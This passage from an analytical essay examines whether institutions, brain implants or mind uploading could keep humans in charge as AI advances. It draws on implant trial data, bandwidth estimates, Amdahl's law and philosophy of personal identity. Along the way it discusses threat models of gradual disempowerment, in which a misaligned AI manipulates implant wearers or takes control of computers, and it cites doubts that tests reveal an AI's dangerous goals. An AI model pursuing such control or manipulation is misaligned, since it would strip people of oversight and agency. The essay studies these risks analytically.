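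Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, doubts that people would quietly accept a gradual loss of influence. He argues that gradual scenarios include feedback that speeds up the loss but leave out feedback that slows it, such as protest, political movements and organised refusal. People respond to what they expect AI to do as well as to what it has done, so conflict could break out long before machines had replaced most workers. Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but argue that it would weaken as the pressures on different institutions reinforced one another. Jedlička's objection is a reason not to treat that weakening as the default outcome, though he expects serious social conflict rather than a smooth escape.

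### Institutions as the brake

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue that the pace of AI's effects on society will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on progress in AI itself. They hold this view even though they call advanced AI a transformative technology, expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research.

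Kapoor and colleagues chart views of AI by how seriously each view takes AI's potential to transform society and how seriously it takes the obstacles between new abilities and their effects. They take both seriously. Technological determinists take only the potential seriously and expect superintelligence to overcome the obstacles. Kapoor and colleagues place many AI company leaders in this group, along with some of the industry's strongest critics, who see slowing AI down as the main way to stay safe. Defenders of the status quo take only the obstacles seriously and want technology to fit existing professions and rules.

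In medicine, for example, determinists expect superintelligence to cure nearly all diseases quickly. Their opponents answer that the delay comes from clinical trials, which take years, rather than from discovering drugs. Kapoor and colleagues agree about the trials, but also ask whether computer simulations could replace some of the testing and how regulators might change to allow it.

They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks where success is easy to check and on open-ended ones. In their first tests of whether AI agents could do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the agents' papers. They plan to repeat the tests as models improve. Because they expect powerful models to be widely available, they favour many defences rather than relying on alignment alone, and they consider society's resilience the most neglected. They think institutions provide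 stability in a turbulent period but need serious reform to keep doing their job.

Two of them, Narayanan and Kapoor, had made a related case earlier in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compared AI with electricity and the internet, which changed society enormously without acting like a separate species, and expected its economic and social effects to take decades. If so, firms could not replace their staff as fast as the competitive pressure described by Kulveit and colleagues would alone suggest. Customers, insurers, courts and regulators would have to adapt, and voters would have time to see what was happening and object.

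Time helps only if people use it, and gradual disempowerment could take decades too. Many of the obstacles are people whose approval a firm or government needs, such as a doctor who must approve a treatment or an official who can refuse a permit. Competition gives firms and governments a reason to remove these people, even though they help humans keep their influence. Removing needless paperwork can speed up drug trials without reducing human control, but reforms that leave nobody able to say no could save more time by giving up some of that control. jesswhittles suggests asking which jobs humanity should refuse to automate because they carry power, such as those in politics and infrastructure. That would mean keeping some bottlenecks on purpose, even where AI could do the work better.

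## Merging through brain implants

Keeping people in charge of important decisions can make a firm or a government slower than rivals that leave decisions to AI. Some technologists propose making people faster by joining their brains to AI, so that people gain its abilities instead of competing against it. Butler's description of machines as extra limbs was a fanciful idea in a newspaper, but companies now raise hundreds of millions of dollars to build brain-computer interfaces, which read signals from the brain, write signals to it, or do both.

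### What merger is supposed to achieve

In his 2017 essay *The Merge*, Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, argued that if two species both want to be dominant and only one can be, they will come into conflict. He called a merger "probably our best-case scenario" because it would put everyone on one team whose members cared about one another. Without a merger, he guessed, humanity would be the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence, like the small program that starts a computer and is then no longer needed. In 2025 he was still writing that "the merge happens slowly", according to TechRadar's *We are past the event horizon*.

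Elon Musk, who founded the implant company Neuralink in 2016, thinks the problem is bandwidth, the amount of information a connection carries per second. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) quotes him as saying that communicating through the fingers is "just too slow". He wants a high-bandwidth link to the brain "such that we can be symbiotic with AI".

In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicts that in the 2030s microscopic devices will enter the brain through its blood vessels and connect the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, to computers elsewhere. People would do part of their thinking on those computers. Human intelligence would eventually expand millions of times over, so people would become superintelligent themselves and would not have to compete with a separate superintelligence.

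In early 2026, OpenAI invested in Merge Labs, a start-up named after the idea of merging with AI. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* describes the company's mission as "bridging biological and artificial intelligence to maximize human ability, agency, and experience". SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI invests in brain-computer interface developer Merge Labs* (2026) cites reports that the start-up raised about $250 million, and says the company wants its device to be "much less invasive" than existing implants and to carry more data.

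As a defence against disempowerment, the argument needs three premises:

1. People fall behind AI mainly because they communicate with machines too slowly.
2. Implants can widen the channel.
3. A person linked to AI in this way would keep the final say.

### Three things people mean by merging

A person can use AI constantly, as people already use their phones. A device can link a person's brain to an AI system that remains separate from them. Or a person and an AI can become a single agent, with one set of goals and no decisions that belong to only one of them.

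The difference shows when the person and the AI disagree. Suppose the AI recommends signing a contract and the person has doubts. Someone who constantly uses AI on a phone can put the phone away. Someone with an implant can refuse or disconnect, although this may be hard if they need the implant to speak. If the person and the AI are one agent, there is no separate person to refuse, and the doubt is one consideration the agent weighs, as a person weighs caution against greed.

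Altman wrote that people could merge with AI by plugging electrodes into their brains, or could "all just become really close friends with a chatbot". Truthdig's *Sam Altman's Dangerous Singularity Delusions* reasonably objects that friendship with a chatbot is not a merger. As evidence that the merge had already begun, Altman wrote that phones directed what people did, feeds determined how they felt, and he had a very hard time resisting the algorithms. This is better evidence that people are losing influence than that they are sharing power with machines.

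The rivalry between humans and AI would end only if the two became a single agent, or at least if the AI cared about people. A brain link alone achieves neither, because it does not change the AI's goals. It would also give a misaligned AI a new way to influence the person it was linked to. If the AI is aligned with humanity, much of the conflict Altman feared never arises, and the remaining reason to merge is to help people keep up.

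### How implants work

Brain cells signal with brief electrical pulses, and an electrode close enough to a cell can detect them. Some implants have needles or threads that enter the brain. Others lie on its surface, and one, the Stentrode, sits in a large vein beside the part of the brain that controls movement. Electrodes inside the brain can detect signals from individual cells, but inserting them may injure small blood vessels. The Stentrode can be implanted without opening the skull, but according to *Brain-computer interface*, an update for clinicians, it has only 16 electrodes, compared with 96 on an early needle array.

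Neuralink's N1 implant has 1,024 electrodes. In January 2024 Noland Arbaugh, who is paralysed from the neck down, became the first person to receive one. Vance recounts in *The Merge*, a *Life* magazine story, that a surgeon removed a circle of Arbaugh's skull and a robot sewed electrode threads into his motor cortex. When Arbaugh thinks about where he wants a cursor to go, the implant wirelessly sends signals from his brain to a computer, which moves the cursor.

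The most detailed record of daily use comes from another system, described in *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026). The study followed a man with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. Surgeons placed 256 electrodes in the part of his motor cortex that controls speech. When he tries to talk, a neural network estimates every 80 milliseconds which speech sound he is attempting. A language model then picks the most likely words from a vocabulary of 125,000, and a synthetic version of his old voice can read them aloud.

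He used the system at home for more than 3,800 hours without researchers present, and kept a full-time job. He averaged 56 words a minute. The decoder got more than 99% of words right when he read prompted sentences aloud at about 31 words a minute, and 96.5% when he mouthed them silently at about 50. In ordinary use, he rated 53% of sentences exactly right without correction, corrected another 13%, and rated 26% mostly correct.

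This is a great success for someone who had lost his speech, but it is slower than healthy speech. The table adds typical speeds and two earlier implant records from *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment*. The last column uses Zheng and Meister's rule of five characters per word and one bit per character.

| Method | Words per minute | Bits per second |
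|---|---|---|
| Natural conversation | 160 | 13 |
| Expert typing | 120 | 10 |
| Implant, vocabulary of 1,024 words | 78 | 6.5 |
| Implant, vocabulary of 125,000 words | 62 | 5.2 |
| Implant, everyday use at home | 56 | 4.7 |
| Typing on a phone | 36 | 3 |

The implant trials enrolled people with severe disabilities, so the figures do not show how fast a healthy user might become. So far, the trials are evidence that implants can restore a lost ability, but not that implants can improve on an intact one.

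Few people have taken part in trials of brain implants. *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces* (Xing, Zhang and Tu, 2026) cites one review that counted 67 people with long-term implants in trials between 1998 and 2023, and another with wider criteria that counted 214. In November 2026 Neuralink said it had worked with more than 30 participants and had permission from the US Food and Drug Administration for a pivotal trial, in which a company gathers evidence to support an application to sell a device. Silverman notes in *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that this is not approval of the implant itself. Neuralink is also testing speech decoding, but peer-reviewed results are still to come, as Myle notes in *Neuralink's Brain Implant Turned Imagined Speech Into Audible Words*.

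The longest-running trial, BrainGate, has the fullest safety record. *Interim Safety Profile From the Feasibility Study* covers 14 people over 12,203 days and lists 68 problems related to the device, six of them serious. On average, each person had about two problems a year and a serious one every five or six years. Xing and colleagues add that about half of the problems were skin irritation or similar changes around the wound or connector. Two participants with earlier brain injuries had seizures four days after surgery, but no one was hospitalized for an infection inside the skull. Four people with the Stentrode had only mild problems in their first year. These groups are too small to reveal rare dangers.

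Most of the needle arrays implanted in 14 people kept detecting intended movements, for up to 7.3 years (Hahn, 2026, *Performance of intracortical microelectrode arrays in people with implanted brain–computer interfaces*). Someone who cannot speak may sensibly accept the risks of an implant. A healthy person has much less to gain from brain surgery because a screen, a keyboard and a microphone already provide most of the same benefits, as Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014).

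### Ten bits a second

Zheng and Meister tested Musk's complaint by estimating how much information people use when they act. Choosing between two equally likely options takes one bit, and each doubling of the options adds another. An expert typist types two words, or ten characters, a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist's rate is about 10 bits per second. Small differences in how hard the typist hits the keys don't count, because they don't change the text.

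Musk thinks our fingers limit how fast we can convey information, but taking them out of the task barely raises the rate. In blindfolded Rubik's cube contests, competitors study the cube before solving it, so the time they take to absorb the arrangement can be measured separately. A cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, and one record holder took in the arrangement in about 5.5 seconds, a rate of about 12 bits per second. A champion who memorised a shuffled pack of cards in 12.74 seconds managed about 18 bits per second.

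Ten bits per second is a rough figure, since Zheng and Meister's table includes 39 for speech in 17 languages and between 28 and 45 for reading. But even 50 bits per second would be tiny compared with what the senses collect. One colour-sensing cell in the eye can transmit about 270 bits per second, and the six million in each eye can transmit about 1.6 billion. The brain reduces roughly a billion bits per second of sensory data to the ten or so that determine what a person does.

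A faster input channel would therefore bring in data that people could not use. Bostrom had made a similar point, noting that the eye already sends the brain millions of bits every second and that the slow part is making sense of the data. He argued that speeding this up would require upgrading almost the whole brain, which would amount to building an artificial general intelligence, an AI with the full range of human mental abilities.

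The proponents' case looks no stronger for output, because implants already record far more data than people send with them. Zheng and Meister estimate that a single cell in the cortex transmits about 10 bits per second. If each of the N1's 1,024 electrodes picked up one such cell, the implant would record about 10,000 bits per second, a thousand times more than its user expresses by typing. By the same estimate, the 256 electrodes in Card and colleagues' participant would record about 2,600 bits per second, while he communicates at about five bits per second.

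Additional electrodes can still make decoding more accurate. Matt Angle, in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, compares this to a speed camera, which needs a sharp image to read a number plate even though the number takes very little data to send. But additional electrodes do not increase the amount of information a person produces.

Zheng and Meister predict that Musk's brain will communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second, and suggest that he could just use a telephone. Their measurements do not quite prove the prediction. Jiang (2026) points out in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* that the measurements all come from people acting through their natural bodies, so the brain might contain a faster stream of plans that nobody has measured. Jiang expects better interfaces to bring real but diminishing gains. A word may be active in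 the brain because someone is reading it, considering it or deliberately not saying it. It becomes a message only when the person chooses it, so a device that can read more also gives its user more to confirm.

Angle, whose company Paradromics makes implants, accepts that people decide slowly but defends high-data implants as a way to restore sight and movement. In his example, a player at a fairground shoots a basketball into the left hoop when a cat appears on a screen and into the right hoop when a dog appears. Each decision carries one bit, so a paralysed player could make it through a very simple device, with a robot throwing the ball. That would leave out the seeing, aiming and throwing that make the game fun. This is a persuasive case for using implants this way, but making it means giving up the claim that they would help people think as fast as AI.

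Another reply is that people could send things that are hard to put into words. In Genetic Literacy Project's *Brain-computer interface* (2023), the researcher Vikash Gilja suggests that Musk is imagining sending mental pictures from one brain to another. An architect who could transmit an imagined building might save hours of explanation. The time saved would depend on how much detail the architect had actually imagined. Zheng and Meister think people overestimate this because the world seems sharp wherever they look.

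A few bits can also do a lot when the listener knows the context. Twenty yes-or-no answers can pick out one item from a million, and one short sentence to an AI agent can start days of work. So the first premise is wrong about why people are slow. The main reason is that they think slowly and follow one train of thought at a time. Zheng and Meister expect that machines will eventually run roads and other systems at thousands of bits per second, and that people will have to stay out of them, as snails should stay off motorways.

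Kurzweil's proposal avoids this objection, because he wants to add thinking power as well as a faster connection. A limit on the unaided brain need not apply to a brain with a large artificial extension. But no one knows what causes the limit, and so what the extension would have to bypass. Current devices for writing to the brain are also crude. Five people who received stimulation through implants for two to ten years felt touch, which can help someone control a robotic hand but is very far from an added thought. Jiang doubts that anyone could upload even a physical skill such as playing the piano, because it depends on the learner's own hands, muscles and habits of correcting mistakes. Even if engineers overcame all this, it would remain an open question whether someone whose thinking was mostly artificial was still the same person.

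### Whether the human would keep the final say

Suppose a project has 100 steps, each of which takes a person one hour. An AI that works 1,000 times faster finishes all of them in six minutes. If a person insists on doing five of the steps, those take five hours and the AI's 95 take under six minutes, so the project takes just over five hours. That is about 20 times faster than a person working alone, but about 50 times slower than the AI alone.

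In general, if the person does a share h of the steps and the AI works s times faster than a person, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law and use it when only part of a program can run faster. If h is 5%, the speedup can never exceed 1/0.05 = 20, however fast the AI becomes. An implant that made the person twice as fast would raise the limit to 40.

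| Speed of the AI alone | With a person doing 5% of the steps | With an implant that doubles the person's speed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times a person's | 6.9 | 8.3 |
| 100 times | 16.8 | 29 |
| 1,000 times | 19.6 | 38.5 |
| No limit | 20 | 40 |

To reach even half the speed of the AI that works 1,000 times faster, the person would have to do those five steps about 48 times faster than before, or cut their share to about one step in a thousand. Where speed decides which firm wins, a firm that takes people out of the work beats one that gives its staff implants, so the competitive pressure that Kulveit and colleagues describe would continue.

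The calculation assumes that the AI has to wait for the person, but it doesn't always have to. A person could set the goals beforehand and review the work while the AI carries on, although they would then catch some mistakes only after the damage was done. Many projects also have to wait for something else, such as a year-long drug trial, and five hours of human judgement would add little delay to those. A law could also require every competitor to include the human steps, so that nobody gained by leaving them out. All of these address the speed problem, but they work just as well for someone without an implant.

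A person could also formally keep the final say while contributing less and less. Jiang expects implants to become faster partly by predicting what their users want, so that users have to make fewer choices. Card and colleagues' system already predicts words, and its errors can be fluent. Its user rated the sentence "he was also creating a video game for killer whales" only "mostly correct". A listener could not tell which words the user had meant and which the software had guessed, but the user could correct the text because he knew what he was trying to say. Someone who merely felt inclined to agree with a whole plan drafted by an AI might have no intention of their own to compare it with, and would be like Oberman's driver, who stopped checking the directions.

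### Power over the wearer

An implant can also pick up things its user never meant to share. Jiang compares a high-bandwidth implant to a side-channel probe, which in computer security is a tool that uncovers secrets through indirect signs such as a chip's power use. The implant might detect tiredness, a change of mood, or a word that the user prepared and then held back. An employer or a government with access to these signals could learn what the user had refused to say. If the device could also stimulate the brain, whoever controlled it might be able to influence the user's feelings or choices. By Pettit's standard, an operator that could do this at will would dominate the user even if it never did so. The operator might be a company, a state or, if AI systems had already gained control of the computers, an AI.

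Dependence gives the operator power even without spying. *Longevity of a Brain-Computer Interface for Amyotrophic Lateral Sclerosis* (Vansteensel, Leinders and colleagues, 2024) describes a woman in Utrecht with ALS who used an implant at home for about seven years. For more than three of them, it was her only way to start a conversation. She stopped using it when her brain signals weakened and it became unreliable. Someone in her position could hardly refuse new terms from the company that maintained the implant. The company might also close. According to The Intrinsic Perspective's *Neuralink's grand vision isn't scientifically supported*, hundreds of blind people have useless or failing eye implants that nobody can repair because the makers went out of business.

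Some proponents take the danger to the wearer's freedom seriously. Angle warns that letting an AI "copilot" take over most of a person's movements reduces that person's agency, and he says nobody who can move would accept this permanently. Designers can also build in protections. Card and colleagues' participant could turn on a privacy mode that stopped the system from recording his data, and he chose when to use the cursor by looking at an on-screen button.

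Supporters of merging also argue more generally that refusing to merge may be worse. Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* says it is hard to imagine people staying in control of the world without a faster "fusion of man and machine", and warns that the limits it considers as an alternative would require unprecedented government surveillance and coercion. Altman thought that nobody could stop the technology, so people should work out what a successful merger would look like. If they are right, there is good reason to study implants and set rules for them early. But needing a remedy does not mean that implants would work, and a rushed merger could give the owners of AI the same power over people that supporters of merging hope to prevent.

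Where the computing happens matters a great deal. The equipment that decodes the ALS patient's speech stands on a cart in his home, so his family can see it and unplug it. A system like that could run on hardware its wearer owned, with software that outsiders had checked. An implant meant to help someone keep up with superintelligence would probably have to connect to an enormous data centre, as in Kurzweil's plan, and few wearers could own one.

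## Merging by copying or replacing the brain

If the brain limits people to about ten bits per second, a faster connection to it will not help much. The philosopher Chalmers (2014) argues in *Mind Uploading* that people who want to match the speed and capacity of machines will probably have to give up their biological brains entirely. They could scan the brain and run the copy as software, or gradually replace the brain with artificial parts.

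### Scanning and gradual replacement

Scanning a brain in enough detail currently means destroying it. In outline, it would work like this:

1. Technicians preserve the brain with chemicals and cut it into sections a few tens of nanometres thick, thousands of times thinner than a hair.
2. Electron microscopes photograph every section.
3. Software traces each neuron through the stack of images and finds its synapses, the points where it passes signals to other neurons. People correct the software's mistakes.
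4. Modellers write equations for how each neuron responds to its inputs, and use recordings from living brains to set the numbers in them.
5. They connect the model to a real or simulated body and run it.

Electron microscope images show where neurons connect, but very little about the molecules that determine how strong a connection is or how experience changes it. Without rules for those changes, a copy of the brain could not learn or form new memories. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 essay, suggests that such a copy might behave plausibly for only seconds or minutes.

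A copy also has to work the same way as the brain it came from. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model might imitate the writer's style very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary left out, it would probably make something up. An emulation, which reproduces the brain's internal workings, would find the memory or report that there was none.

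The best-known proposal for gradual replacement uses tiny robots. A robot attaches itself to a neuron, learns how the neuron responds to its inputs, and takes over once it can imitate the neuron well enough. It then moves on to another neuron, perhaps leaving a radio link to a computer that does the first neuron's work. The person could stay awake throughout.

Nobody has built such a robot. It would have to fit between living cells without damaging them and learn how one neuron deals with thousands of connections, chemical signals and changes over time. A human brain has 86 billion neurons, so replacing one a second would take about 2,700 years. Finishing in ten years would mean replacing more than 270 every second.

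### From a fly's brain to a human one

Complete wiring maps exist only for small animals. In October 2024 the FlyWire consortium published a map of an adult female fruit fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. The MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026) describes a larger map, published that September, which covers 166,700 neurons in a male fly's brain and nerve cord and took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour.

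| Animal | Neurons | Largest part mapped in full detail |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm *C. elegans* | about 300 | Whole nervous system |
| Fruit fly | about 140,000 in the brain | Whole brain and nerve cord |
| Mouse | about 70 million | 1 mm³ of cortex, 0.2% of the brain |
| Human | about 86 billion | 1 mm³ of cortex, 0.00007% of the brain |

The mouse sample, published in 2025, contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. People have checked only a small fraction of its neurons by hand. In the human sample, they have fully checked 104 of about 16,000.

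At 44 years per 166,700 neurons, mapping a human brain would take about 23 million years of work. Schons reports in *Building Brains on a Computer* that a recent Google tool cuts the human checking by a factor of about 80. Even if the tool cut all the labour by that factor, nearly 300,000 years of work would remain, so mapping a human brain depends on automating almost all of the work.

A map of a brain's wiring is only a start towards emulating it. Scientists published the roundworm's wiring in 1986, but nobody has built a faithful emulation of the worm. Researchers have never recorded more than about half of its neurons at once, partly because its head moves too much. Without fuller recordings, modellers have to guess many of the numbers in their equations.

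In March 2026 the company Eon Systems connected a model of the fly's brain to a simulated body. Its virtual fly follows taste cues towards food, stops to clean off dust, and then eats. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains that each model neuron keeps a running total of its inputs, which fades over time, and fires if the total passes a threshold. The brain and body models exchange signals every 15 milliseconds. The team chose by hand how strongly certain neurons steer the body, and the model largely leaves out learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger.

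Some people announced this as the first upload of a fly. The Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* objects that the walking and grooming were routines in the body model, which the brain model only switched on. Even random signals could make such a body appear to behave like a fly. The objection is right, and Eon Systems concedes much of it in its own account. But an earlier version of the brain model, without a body, roughly matched recordings from real flies tasting sugar, so the wiring map does contain useful information about behaviour.

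The largest simulation so far had as many neurons as a human brain but almost none of the detail. According to Schons, researchers at Fudan University in China ran 86 billion simplified neurons on 14,000 graphics processors in 2024. They needed about ten hours to simulate five minutes of brain activity. They estimated the wiring from an MRI scan, which is far too coarse to show single cells, and gave each neuron about 600 synapses, a fifth to a tenth of the real number.

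Schons expects an accurate emulation of an animal with under a million neurons within three to eight years. He guesses that a mouse emulation would cost about $1 billion and arrive in the 2030s, and a human one would cost tens of billions and arrive by the late 2040s. He warns that the costs could be ten times higher and that the human emulation could take another 20 to 50 years. The human dates are for a generic brain, built from many people's data, without any one person's memories and personality.

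Advanced AI could bring the dates forward, especially by taking over the checking. But preparing tissue would still take weeks, and researchers would want to test the whole process on mice before destroying a person's brain. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that even a superintelligence would need at least about a year.

A project announced at Stanford in November 2026 has a name that sounds similar to uploading, but its aim is different. *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (The Transmitter, 2026) reports that the project will train a model of the human brain on data that scientists plan to collect over five years. Such a model could predict brain activity well without containing anyone's memories. The article also reports doubts about whether the project is feasible or useful.

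### Whether the copy would be conscious

Chalmers separates the question of whether an upload would be conscious from whether it would be the same person as the original. An upload could be conscious and still be a different person, as an identical twin is.

Chalmers's argument that an upload would be conscious starts with gradually replacing neurons with artificial parts. If each part responds to every input exactly as the old neuron did, the person behaves as before and still says that they are conscious. If their consciousness suddenly disappeared, replacing one tiny part would have destroyed all of it, which seems very unlikely. If it faded, the person might at some stage see only in black and white but sincerely insist that colours looked as bright as ever. Chalmers finds it hard to believe that someone who was thinking clearly could be so wrong about their own experience. He concludes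 that consciousness would probably remain throughout, and that a complete upload would have it too.

People can be badly wrong about their own experience. Patients with Anton's syndrome are blind but insist that they can see. However, they also bump into furniture, whereas the person in Chalmers's example would function perfectly. This difference supports Chalmers, but it also means that no behavioural test could show whether he was right, because the person would say and do the same things whether or not their consciousness had faded.

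Some philosophers hold that only living things can be conscious, and would accept the odd consequences of fading consciousness. Chalmers answers that nobody knows how neurons produce consciousness either, and that no known difference between neurons and silicon explains why only neurons could. This is a good reason to take conscious uploads seriously, but a much weaker reason to have one's brain destroyed, especially since the argument assumes that exact artificial substitutes are possible.

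### Whether the copy would be the same person

For identity, Chalmers imagines that surgeons replace 1% of Dave's brain each month for 100 months. Call the result after n months Daveₙ. The argument then runs:

1. For every n below 100, Daveₙ₊₁ is the same person as Daveₙ, and Dave₁ is the same person as Dave.
2. If each of these is the same person as the one before, then Dave₁₀₀ is the same person as Dave.
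3. So Dave₁₀₀ is the same person as Dave.

The second premise follows from the logic of identity: if a is b and b is c, then a is c. Anyone who rejects the first premise has to say that replacing some particular 1% of his brain ended Dave's life. If the surgeons instead replaced one neuron at a time, the loss of a single neuron would have to kill him, although people lose neurons all the time.

A sceptic can reply that survival comes in degrees. If each month preserved 99% of whatever makes Dave himself, only about 37% would remain after 100 months, even though no single month had killed him. Chalmers finds this hard to accept, because the brain's ordinary replacement of its own matter might then be slowly killing everyone. But in ordinary replacement a living brain rebuilds itself with living tissue, which could matter if being a particular person depends on being a particular living organism.

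Chalmers also tries to extend the argument to scanning. If Dave survives replacement over months, it seems he should also survive it over hours, minutes or seconds. Instant replacement, the limit of this process, amounts to destroying the brain and starting a copy. One reply is that Dave's identity depends on the intermediate stages. Similarly, a ship seems to stay the same ship if its owners replace every plank over the years, while a replica built from scratch seems to be a new one.

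Scanning could leave both the original person and a copy, which counts against the view that people would survive as their copies. Suppose a future scanner makes a digital copy of Dave's brain and leaves the original unharmed. Chalmers calls the two resulting people BioDave and DigiDave. BioDave naturally keeps Dave's house and friends, because he is Dave, so DigiDave seems to be somebody else. If so, it is strange to think that DigiDave would have been Dave if the scanner had killed BioDave.

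The philosopher Derek Parfit offered an answer to this problem in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), though he was not writing about uploading. In his thought experiment, surgeons put the two halves of someone's brain into separate bodies, and both halves work well. The two resulting people cannot both be identical to the original, because they are not identical to each other. But each continues the original's memories, plans and character. Parfit held that people should care about this continuity of mind, and that strict identity matters less. On this view, Dave has what matters in both BioDave and DigiDave. That would comfort Dave if he were dying, but it doesn't settle legal questions such as which of the two owns his property.

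The philosopher Susan Schneider thinks that uploading could amount to death. Her book *Artificial You* (2019), excerpted in Nautilus, criticises "patternism", the idea that a person is the pattern of computation in their brain. Her example is Robert Sawyer's novel *Mindscan*, in which Jake Sullivan, who has an inoperable brain tumour, pays a company to copy his mind into an android. He expects to wake up in the new body, but gets out of the scanner in the old one, still dying. Patternism implies that the man and the android are both Jake, although they are plainly two people.

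Schneider considers adding a requirement that a person follow a continuous path through space and time. Under this requirement, the man is Jake and the android is an impostor, but no customer survives by being scanned. Nautilus' *Would you have any cosmetic neurology done* quotes her calling uploading "suicide" and saying that an upload would not be conscious. In an interview with Horgan in *Who Wants to Be a Cyborg?*, she was more open and expected that people would eventually learn whether microchips can support consciousness.

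Her requirement of a continuous path is a stronger objection to scanning than to gradual replacement, because the brain never jumps from one place to another when surgeons replace its parts inside the skull. She also worries that replacement would end a person's conscious life if chips cannot support consciousness, and that too many changes might result in a different person. Parfit's followers could agree with her that the android is not Jake and still deny that Jake has lost what matters.

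Philosophers are split on whether a person would survive if a machine destroyed them and built an exact duplicate from new matter. Chalmers cites a 2009 survey in which 38% of those who answered leaned towards calling this survival and 31% towards calling it death. He is fairly confident that people would survive gradual replacement of the brain, but he would hesitate to undergo a destructive scan. Scientists are closer to making the scan possible than gradual replacement.

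### Copied, edited and owned

An upload that was conscious and had human values might help humanity keep control, even if the original person had died. But it might have no power of its own, because whoever ran its computer could pause it, copy it, delete it or restore it to an earlier state. An employer could try a hundred ways of asking it to work unpaid overtime, resetting it after each refusal, and then use the one that worked. By Pettit's standard, the upload would be far less free than someone with a brain implant.

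In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson describes what a society of uploads, or "ems", might be like. He assumes that emulation arrives before other kinds of AI can do most human jobs. Employers then copy the most productive people, so nearly all ems descend from a few hundred humans. Because workers can be copied, wages fall to about the cost of running an em. Many copies do a single task and then end or retire. Most ems think much faster than people, and the economy doubles every month or so. Ordinary humans cannot compete for work and have to live on what they own.

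Whether this would disempower humanity depends partly on whether ems count as human. If they do, copies of a few hundred people would hold nearly all the influence. If they don't, humanity would be disenfranchised. Either way, most people now alive would have little say, even if emulation worked perfectly.

Competition could also change what the uploads valued. Suppose one upload in a thousand is willing to give up all leisure, and this lets their numbers grow 10% more than the others' in each round of copying. They would be the majority after 73 rounds, or about six years if each round took a month. This would not require editing anyone's mind, though editing could speed it up. Laws that limited copying or guaranteed every upload some free time could prevent it, if every place with enough computers enforced them. Uploads would face the same competitive pressure that Kulveit and colleagues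 describe for people.

Uploads might not even win that competition. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that one upload would need about 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, mainly to hold the state of its synapses in memory. At $2 an hour per chip, an upload would cost $40,000 an hour, compared with about $200 for a senior professional. The essay estimates that uploads would run at most about five times as fast as a human, so the equivalent of one hour of human thinking would cost at least $8,000. The same chips could run between 1,250 and 2,500 copies of a leading AI model. These figures are rough, and better software could make uploads much cheaper. They could also prove more expensive, since Schons gives the same number of chips for the simplest model neurons, and more detailed ones could need more.

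Extra speed would help uploads oversee AI, but only up to a point. If a person does 5% of the steps in a task and an AI does the rest 1,000 times faster than a person would, the task gets done about 20 times faster than it would by a person alone. Replacing the person with an upload that runs at five times human speed would raise that to about 91 times, but the AI working alone would still be about 11 times faster than the AI and upload together.

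### Uploads as safer holders of power

Supporters of uploading can accept all this and still prefer uploads to AI built from scratch. Developers have to train human values into an AI and cannot be sure they have succeeded, while a faithful upload would start with a human's values. People also have long experience of how humans think, cheat and lose their tempers. A government could choose someone with a good record and run copies of that person to supervise AI systems, or slowly enhance an upload until it became a superintelligence that still cared about people.

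The case depends on the upload being faithful. Ordinary drugs and lack of sleep can alter someone's mood, memory and judgement, so small errors in how an upload's synapses change could too. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* warns that such an upload might be "effectively drunk or insane". Enhancing the upload would alter its mind far more than a drug does, and nobody knows whether its original values would survive.

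Even a perfect copy of a decent person would be in a position no human has been in. A good record as a judge or a parent is limited evidence of how someone would behave with a million copies of themselves and no one of equal power. The copies would share one person's blind spots and might side with one another, so giving them power could amount to a dictatorship. Uploading many different people and letting them check one another would reduce this danger but cost much more.

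The essay adds that researchers can already inspect and test AI models much more thoroughly than they could a copied brain. This is true, but METR's reviewers were not confident that such tests would reveal an AI's dangerous goals. An accurate upload would have the advantage that people would know roughly what kinds of failure to expect.

Timing is a bigger problem. Schons first became interested in emulation as a way to reduce the risks from AI, but is now less sure it can, because AI is developing so quickly. AI agents already do much of the work that Hanson expected ems to do, while the best emulated fly cannot learn. Uploads could probably arrive in time only if governments halted the development of more powerful AI for years. The essay gives about a 1% chance that both the world would agree to such a halt and uploads would be useful. Even then, uploading might not be the best use of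 the time, because researchers could work on aligning AI directly.

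## Whether replacement by machines would be a loss

An upload of a decent person would at least carry human memories and values into a world run by machines. Successionism is the view that humanity's successors need no human past, and that the world would lose nothing important if they replaced humans. Whether this view is right is a separate question from whether an AI in power would value humans, because the AI could be wrong about what humans are worth.

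Torres (2026) argues in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* that the label is too narrow, because many people in Silicon Valley who reject successionism still expect "posthumans" to take over from the biological species, and accept this as long as the posthumans are transformed versions of themselves. Someone who wants biological humans to continue may see little difference between the two views. But a person who hopes to live on as an upload is relying on a link between the old self and the new one, while a successionist has to show that beings without that link could be good successors.

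### Mind children and worthy successors

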